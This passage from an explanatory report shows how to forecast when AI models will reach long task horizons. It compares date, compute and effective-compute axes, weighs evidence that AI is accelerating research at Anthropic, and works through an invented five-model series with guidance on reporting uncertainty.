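Defenders of date trends can point out that when one way of improving models becomes expensive or stops working, developers put their money and staff into another. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet capabilities grew faster in that period than before, largely because of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. A forecaster in 2023 who knew that pretraining was about to stall would have predicted a slowdown. A forecaster who simply extended the date trend would have been more accurate, even without knowing what would replace pretraining.

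Developers can also move compute between uses. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one of their checks that final training runs take a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. If the total stopped growing and the company raised that share to half, its next training run could still be five times larger, which is a year of growth at Epoch's rate. In 2025, Epoch AI similarly expected that labs could keep scaling training compute at that rate for another one to two years by reallocating compute, even if their total compute grew more slowly.

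That move works only once. It also reduces experimental compute, by 44% in the example, so the company would find fewer improvements for later models.

Growth from scaling up reinforcement learning may run out in the same way. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that the horizons of 2025 models doubled every 3.5 months, or grew about tenfold a year. It includes a scenario in which the doubling time returns to seven months by the end of 2026, and predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of compute spending. A company can easily multiply a small reinforcement learning budget by ten, but if it already uses half its compute for reinforcement learning, it can at most double that amount without buying or renting more chips.

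Reinforcement learning, experiments, synthetic data and longer reasoning all need chips, as pretraining does. A date trend is therefore much more likely to continue through a stall in pretraining than through a stall in total compute. The experience of 2023 to 2025 is good evidence about the first case but little evidence about the second.

Investment can also affect scores late and all at once. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of comments on LessWrong, gw (2026) attributes the sudden drop in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 partly to chips OpenAI already had. On this account, the company couldn't make full use of those chips or its accumulated research until it fixed its problems with larger pretraining runs. gw doesn't claim to be certain but thinks this should be the default explanation unless someone offers a better one. If gw is right, a forecaster who compares 2026 scores with 2026 spending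 will credit that year's spending with progress that earlier investment paid for.

### AI that speeds up research

If AI systems do more of the research, methods could improve faster without more spending. The best evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees.

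Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

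These numbers are uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the same benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean that part of the acceleration isn't real, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

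Outsiders can't resolve this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it was open to several interpretations. The public record is also ambiguous. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could show a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, though Anthropic's unreleased models make that reading hard to defend. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it tells us little about laboratory work.

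Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress. The equation for g_h shows the first step. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve 3.5-fold (Whitfill and colleagues' estimate, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 37). Effective compute then grows by 0.60 + 0.54 = 1.14 OOMs a year. To double that total without faster compute growth, the contribution from methods would have to rise from 0.54 to 1.68 OOMs, or about threefold. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

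The second step is to convert progress in methods into the labor needed to produce it. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, progress depends on the square root of each, so tripling progress with the same compute takes nine times the labor. Cotra gets a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

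For the same reason, a fixed speedup doesn't produce a permanently steeper trend. Cotra argues that AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold the new pace, unless compute also grows faster. A forecaster who doubles the slope through 2030 assumes the speedup will keep increasing until then.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts that AI deserves most of the credit. When researchers work faster, a company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a different input. Tadepalli uses a model in which

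software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI quadruples a company's effective labor. With the same research compute, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast. If the company also quadruples research compute, progress becomes four times as fast, and AI labor alone accounts for only 38% of the increase (1.1 out of 3). Tadepalli puts AI's real share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50%. That estimate relies partly on what Anthropic had reason to do, so it is weaker evidence than a measurement of what Anthropic did. But if Tadepalli is right, a large part of the acceleration came from extra compute and could fade if investment slowed.

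AI research can therefore offset some loss of investment, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how much. The estimates also come from a period when the company's compute was growing rapidly, so they are weak evidence about what would happen without that growth.

### Where the inputs stand in late 2026

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives recent growth rates for several inputs. The table also includes Epoch AI's separate estimates for training compute and the largest data center.

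| Input | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5 times | since 2024 |
| Total AI computing capacity | 2.6 times | latest year |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6 times | latest year |
| Capacity of the largest data center | 3.3 times | since August 2024 |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3 times | recent trend |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4 times | since 2023 |
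| Frontier training compute | 5 times | since 2020 |

Growth in chip sales has slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Capacity to run agents has grown much faster than raw compute, which helps developers with reinforcement learning and long test runs. A forecaster who tracks only FLOP would miss this growth in capacity.

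The leading companies' compute can't keep growing faster than the world's supply forever. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025. If their compute grew fourfold a year and the total grew 2.5-fold, their share would grow 1.6-fold a year, from 25% to 100% in about three years. Their growth would have to slow before then unless chip production sped up. Epoch AI notes that AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so a faster buildout would require dramatic economic changes.

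Training runs may also have stopped getting longer, which would slow growth in training compute. Epoch AI's 90% interval for when run length reaches its economic limit is August 2025 to September 2029.

Larger compute projects take longer to complete. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a large data center takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five years. Its rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in compute adds a year between planning a project and using it. OpenAI's trend at the time implied a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

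This slowdown hasn't appeared in spending yet. The 2025 analysis started from growth of 2.2-fold a year at OpenAI, and Epoch's later estimate is threefold. Some projects have also been built faster than usual, such as xAI's Colossus data center, which took 122 days.

Financing may become the tighter limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from investors. AI shares fell sharply in the autumn. Reuters's *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reports that investors were worried about financing and about returns on AI spending.

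But revenue has been growing faster. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026. If that continues, developers can pay for more of their compute themselves. Because data centers take years to build, the fall in share prices would mostly affect compute that comes online from 2028, and is unlikely to show up in the scores of models released next spring.

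Developers might also slow down on purpose. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in September to improve its models more slowly. Developers could do this by adopting the shared limits on pretraining loss described in Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

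The rule's effect on a trend would depend on what it limits. Lorica reports Anthropic's warning that a limit on pretraining would encourage labs to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the wait to find better training methods. Tadepalli favors restricting research compute, which would be harder to work around because developers need it both for larger runs and for better methods.

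### Running the check

The forecaster first plots the inputs on a logarithmic scale, over the same period as the score trend. Total research compute is the best single series, but developers rarely publish it, so forecasters often have to use spending instead. Epoch estimates that hardware price-performance improves about 1.35-fold a year, so if spending triples each year, the compute it buys grows about fourfold a year. The forecaster should also try shifting the input series by six months or a year, since it takes time to turn compute into a released model.

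The next step is to compare growth in the first and second halves of the period. Chip sales, for example, grew at a fairly steady 2.5-fold a year for a trend that starts in 2024, but not for one that starts in 2023. The comparison can turn out in several ways:

- If inputs and scores both grew steadily, the date trend is a forecast of what happens if that input growth continues.
- If inputs grew steadily but scores sped up, better methods, a shift between inputs or AI research may be responsible, and the forecaster needs a reason to expect the faster pace to last.
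- If input growth slowed but scores didn't, developers probably found a substitute, and the forecaster should ask how much room it has left.

The last step is to forecast under continued, slower and faster input growth. A simple formula covers the range of views about how much compute matters:

new pace = old pace × [w + (1 − w) × (future compute growth / past compute growth)]

The pace is measured in doublings per year and compute growth in orders of magnitude per year. The share of progress that would continue if compute stopped growing is w. In the model from Whitfill and colleagues, w is 0, while the estimates from Ho and colleagues imply that it is 0.46 to 0.69. A plain date trend is correct if compute growth doesn't change or if w is 1.

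One example is the faster Lyptus forecast, in which the horizon doubles every 5.7 months and the threshold is 160 hours. In the table, compute growth changes from January 2027, and for simplicity the change is assumed to affect the horizon immediately.

| Compute growth from 2027 | Crossing if w = 0 | Crossing if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | October 2028 | October 2028 |
| Half as fast | August 2030 | June 2029 |
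| One and a half times as fast | March 2028 | June 2028 |

A slowdown delays the crossing by more than an equal speedup brings it forward. If compute growth halves, the crossing comes 8 months later in one column and 22 months later in the other, so the forecaster's estimate of w matters as much as the investment scenario.

The forecaster can treat AI research as a separate scenario. If it doubled the pace from January 2027 and compute growth didn't change, the crossing would come in December 2027. The forecaster has to check that the fitted trend doesn't already include part of this speedup, which is a real risk for any series with models from 2026.

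The delay from a slowdown also depends on how far away the threshold is. With a threshold of 40 hours instead of 160, the unchanged trend crosses in November 2027. Halving compute growth with w at 0 delays the crossing by only 10 months, because more than half of the doublings come before the slowdown begins.

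## One score series on four axes: a worked example and how to report it

An invented series shows what each axis contributes more clearly than a real one, because the forecaster knows every input exactly. In this example, developers release one frontier model a year. Each has a 50% time horizon four times as long as the previous model's and takes four times as much training compute, including post-training. Methods improve threefold a year, and testers give every model 2.5 million tokens per task.

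| Model | Time horizon | Training compute (FLOP) | Efficiency multiplier | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 seconds | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 3.75 minutes | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 3 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 15 minutes | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 9 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 4 | 1 hour | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 27 | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |
| 5 | 4 hours | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 81 | 2.1 × 10²⁸ |

The threshold is 160 hours, which is 40 times the latest horizon, or 1.60 orders of magnitude (OOMs) away.

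### Three slopes and one crossing date

Against release date, the horizon grows by log₁₀(4) = 0.60 OOMs a year. The crossing is therefore 1.60 / 0.60 = 2.7 years away.

The slope against training compute is 1.00, because the horizon and the compute both grow fourfold. The crossing level is 40 times the compute of model 5, or about 10²⁸ FLOP. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, a developer reaches that level in 2.7 years.

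Effective compute grows 12-fold a year (four times three), or 1.08 OOMs, so the slope is 0.60 / 1.08 = 0.56 per OOM. The threshold is about 2.9 OOMs of effective compute away, which again takes 2.7 years to cover.

All three lines pass through every point, so they fit equally well. A forecaster who tries several axes on a series like this and gets the same date each time hasn't confirmed the date. The dates match because the inputs grew steadily and the forecaster assumed that growth would continue at the same pace.

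### When the inputs change pace

Now suppose that compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year, which is half the old pace in OOMs. The table gives the years to the crossing on each axis. In the third row, progress in methods also halves in OOMs, from threefold to about 1.7-fold a year. In the last row, compute growth stays at fourfold, but methods improve ninefold a year, twice their old pace in OOMs.

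| Compute growth per year | Improvement in methods per year | Release date | Training compute | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 times | 3 times | 2.7 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 2.7 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 4 times | 9 times | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

The date fit gives 2.7 years in every row because it has no input that could change. The effective compute fit responds to both inputs, but the forecaster must supply a growth rate for each.

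The training compute fit gives 5.3 years whether or not progress in methods slows. In the invented history, each OOM of extra compute came with 0.79 OOMs of better methods, and the slope of 1.00 includes both (0.56 × 1.79 = 1.00). A forecaster who applies that slope to slower compute growth therefore implicitly assumes that progress in methods slows in the same proportion. The third row gives the same result using the effective compute fit, with that assumption made explicit.

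The assumption may be correct. Whitfill and colleagues also tie progress in methods to compute. The estimates they cite for OpenAI imply about 0.95 OOMs of better methods for each OOM of experimental compute, not far from the 0.79 here. They treat the slowdown in methods as immediate, although in their equations it takes some months, so even on their view 5.3 years is slightly too long. If methods improve mostly through researchers' ideas, 3.7 years is the better estimate.

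The last row is there because methods may be speeding up. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was about twice the old pace, but *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. If the invented series sped up by that much from now on, the crossing would come in 0.9 to 2.0 years. Lifland and colleagues shortened their own forecasts in response. Assuming no deliberate slowdown, they now all expect AI in 2027 that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. A forecast on a training compute axis would not reflect such a speedup until new models appeared above the line.

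For real models, central estimates of the yearly gain from better methods range from 1.9-fold to 6-fold or more. Refitting the slope with 1.9 instead of 3 changes the forecast in the second row to 4.0 years, and refitting it with 6 changes the forecast to 3.4. Using 6 without refitting the slope of 0.56 would give 2.7 years, as if the slowdown in compute made no difference.

### Counting releases instead

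To put the same history on a model-rank axis, suppose developers released three frontier models a year and the table lists every third one. Each release then lengthened the horizon by a factor of 1.59, the cube root of 4. Eight more releases would lengthen it by a factor of 40, so the eighth model from now crosses the threshold. At three releases a year, that takes 2.7 years.

A forecast that counts releases is wrong if the release rate changes, because it holds the gain per release fixed. If developers start releasing six models a year, it puts the threshold eight models, or only 1.3 years, away. But if compute and methods grow as before, each release then lengthens the horizon by a factor of only 1.26, and the threshold is sixteen models away.

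Release rates do change this quickly. McFadyen and colleagues compare three successive releases of Claude Opus, from May 2025, November 2025 and February 2026, and the interval between releases fell from six months to three.

### A wrong compute figure for the newest model

Even Epoch AI's best grade for compute estimates allows an error of up to threefold. Suppose an outsider overstates the compute of model 5 by that much, at 7.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and gets the other four right. The fitted slope falls from 1.00 to about 0.85, and the line reaches 160 hours at 4.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP, four times the true crossing level. If the outsider instead understates the figure threefold, the slope rises to 1.15 and the crossing level is 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, an 11-fold difference from the overstated case.

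The position of the error also matters. If the outsider instead overstates model 3's compute threefold, the crossing level rises only 1.7-fold, because a point in the middle of the series has little influence on the slope. Real series have their least reliable compute figures at the end, where errors change the crossing level most. Drawing the missing figures repeatedly from a plausible range, as described earlier, would at least show how much the crossing level varies as a result.

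The overstated figure affects the crossing date less than the crossing level. It also makes compute appear to have grown fivefold a year, and a forecaster who extends that rate gets 2.5 years instead of 2.7. The date changes little because the faster growth mostly cancels out the longer distance to the crossing. The error matters most to someone who needs the compute level itself, such as a legislator who wants to write a FLOP threshold into law.

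Leaving out post-training has a similar effect to understating the compute. Suppose reinforcement learning accounted for half of model 5's compute and almost none of the earlier models' compute. Counting only pretraining then puts model 5 at 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and halves the crossing level.

The choice of frontier rule can also change the crossing level, even when all the figures are correct. Suppose a small model comes out in the same month as model 5, with a horizon of two hours and only 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) keeps only models with a longer horizon than any previous one, which excludes the small model. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues keep a model if none with less compute did better. This adds the small model and removes models 3 and 4, which used more compute and did worse. The slope stays at 1.00, but the crossing level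 falls by almost half, to 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Both rules are reasonable for the axis they were designed for, so a reader needs to know which one the forecaster used.

### Errors on the vertical axis

Changing the horizontal axis doesn't reduce errors in the horizons. METR (2026) estimates that a single model's horizon is usually uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. If all five invented horizons are too low or too high by a factor of two, the slope doesn't change, but the crossing moves by one doubling time, to 2.2 or 3.2 years.

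An error in the newest horizon alone is worse. If model 5's true horizon is two hours and the other four are right, the slope also flattens, and the crossing is 3.5 years away, counting from the corrected horizon. This is a realistic risk because the newest horizons depend on the longest tasks, which are the hardest to time. In its enlarged suite, METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

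The newest models' horizons are also the most sensitive to analysts' choices. When METR refitted Claude Opus 4.6's results with about a dozen reasonable curves, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Using only the private tasks cut the 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7, mostly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of public tasks.

The token budget can have a larger effect than any of these. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the trend for models from the past year is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million, and the horizon at the frontier rises from roughly 2 hours to 14. If the invented series responded in the same way, its latest horizon would be 28 hours and growing about ninefold a year, so the crossing would be 0.8 years away instead of 2.7. On the compute axis, the crossing level for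 the same five models would fall 13-fold, from 10²⁸ FLOP to 7.6 × 10²⁶.

The forecaster also has to choose the shape of the curve. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable shapes to METR's results and finds that they fit the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. In the invented series, each doubling takes six months. If each future doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the crossing comes in 1.9 years, and if each takes 10% more, it comes in 3.6 years. Changes this small would be hard to detect with five data points, or even fifteen.

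### The reporting table

A forecast should begin with the name of the test, the reliability level and the threshold with its unit. The unit matters because METR counts a month as 167 working hours, whereas a calendar month has about 720 hours. Using 720 hours as the threshold in the example would move the crossing from 2.7 years to 3.7 years.

The next table lists what else a reader needs in order to redo the calculation, filled in for the invented series.

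| Item | Entry for the invented series | Sign that a forecast left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Axis | Effective compute, with release date for comparison | Progress "per generation", or a slope without a unit |
| Frontier rule | Longer horizon than every earlier model | Weaker models appear on the chart after stronger ones |
| Period fitted | Models 1 to 5, all five years | A doubling time with no starting date |
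| Source of compute figures | Exact, because the series is invented | Closed models have compute figures without error bars |
| Post-training | Counted for every model | Reasoning models lie far above the line |
| Token budget | 2.5 million per task for every model | The newest scores come from a different tester or setup |
| Assumed input growth | Four scenarios, in the next table | A compute fit gives a date but no growth rate for compute |
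| Crossing range | One range for each scenario | A single date, perhaps even a month |

The ranges below come from the effective compute fit. They allow only for a twofold error in all the horizons, so a real forecast would need wider ranges.

| Scenario | Compute growth per year | Improvement in methods per year | Years to crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past growth continues | 4 times | 3 times | 2.2 to 3.2 |
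| Compute slows | 2 times | 3 times | 3.0 to 4.4 |
| Compute and methods slow | 2 times | 1.7 times | 4.3 to 6.3 |
| Methods speed up | 4 times | 9 times | 1.5 to 2.2 |

Reporting only the extremes, 1.5 to 6.3 years, would hide the most useful information, which is that the first and third ranges don't overlap. Because they don't, someone who learns next year whether compute growth has slowed can discard part of the table. If the forecaster has probabilities for the scenarios, printing them next to the ranges helps readers who disagree substitute their own.

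For a real series, the report should record the source of each model's compute figure: a developer's statement, a count from parameters and tokens, a hardware estimate or a guess. The entry for the token budget should also list what else the testers allowed. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. This added 25 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they weren't.

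It is also worth reporting whether the score was still rising at the cap. McFadyen and colleagues calculate this as

remaining growth = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

Remaining growth is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model solves 62% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 65% with 50 million, its remaining growth is about 10 points, so its score is only a lower bound on what it can do. Growth below 1 point is classed as weak. On AISI's hacking tasks, all ten models analyzed still had remaining growth above 1 point at 50 million tokens.

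### Warning signs in published forecasts

Forecasters who present a compute level as a barrier often haven't stated a growth rate for methods. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* extends its line to tasks that would take a person 100 years, finds that they need about 10³⁵ FLOP, and concludes that such a model is out of reach without a breakthrough in software or hardware. But the slope mixes the effects of compute and better methods, as the post warns. The conclusion therefore assumes no ordinary improvement in methods once compute stops growing, which is the same hidden assumption that produced 5.3 years in the example.

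A commenter on the same post gives an effective compute forecast based on a much weaker source, figures that OpenAI's o3 guessed at the commenter's request. On those guesses, a one-month horizon was about 3.5 OOMs beyond o3, and AI would reach it around early 2029 if effective compute grew tenfold a year. The commenter states both where the figures came from and what growth rate the date assumes. A reader who expects fivefold growth can therefore recalculate and get five years instead of three and a half, which wouldn't be possible with a more polished forecast that gave only the date.

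When a doubling time keeps getting shorter, readers should check the period and token budget behind it. AISI's estimate for its own cyber tests had already fallen from 8 months to 4.7. For models from the past year on those tests, The Decoder gives 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million tokens and 40 to 50 days with 50 million. At these rates, models would cross a threshold 40 times the current horizon in anywhere from about seven months to three and a half years. A doubling time quoted without its period and token budget leaves out most of what determines that date.

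Gaps in the list of models are easier to miss. METR warns that its published horizons are not a complete record of the most capable models, and in May 2026 it had published none for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A forecaster who applies a frontier rule to METR's list therefore chooses the best only from the models METR tested. The report should name any missing model that would probably have set a record, because one strong model at the end of a short series can change the slope noticeably.

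Too much precision is another warning sign. METR considers it pointless to ask whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, since the measurements are too imprecise for such distinctions. In the example, a 20% longer horizon brings the crossing forward by only about a month and a half, while the twofold measurement error moves it by six months in either direction. A forecast that names a particular month is probably the central estimate of one scenario, with the rest left out.

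AISI explains Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon in a sentence that also gives the token budget, the testing setup and the kind of task. A crossing forecast for the invented series could do the same: "With 2.5 million tokens per task, and if compute keeps growing fourfold a year and methods keep improving threefold a year, we expect a frontier model to reach a 50% horizon of 160 working hours in 2.2 to 3.2 years. If compute growth falls to twofold a year and methods keep improving at the same rate, we expect 3.0 to 4.4 years."
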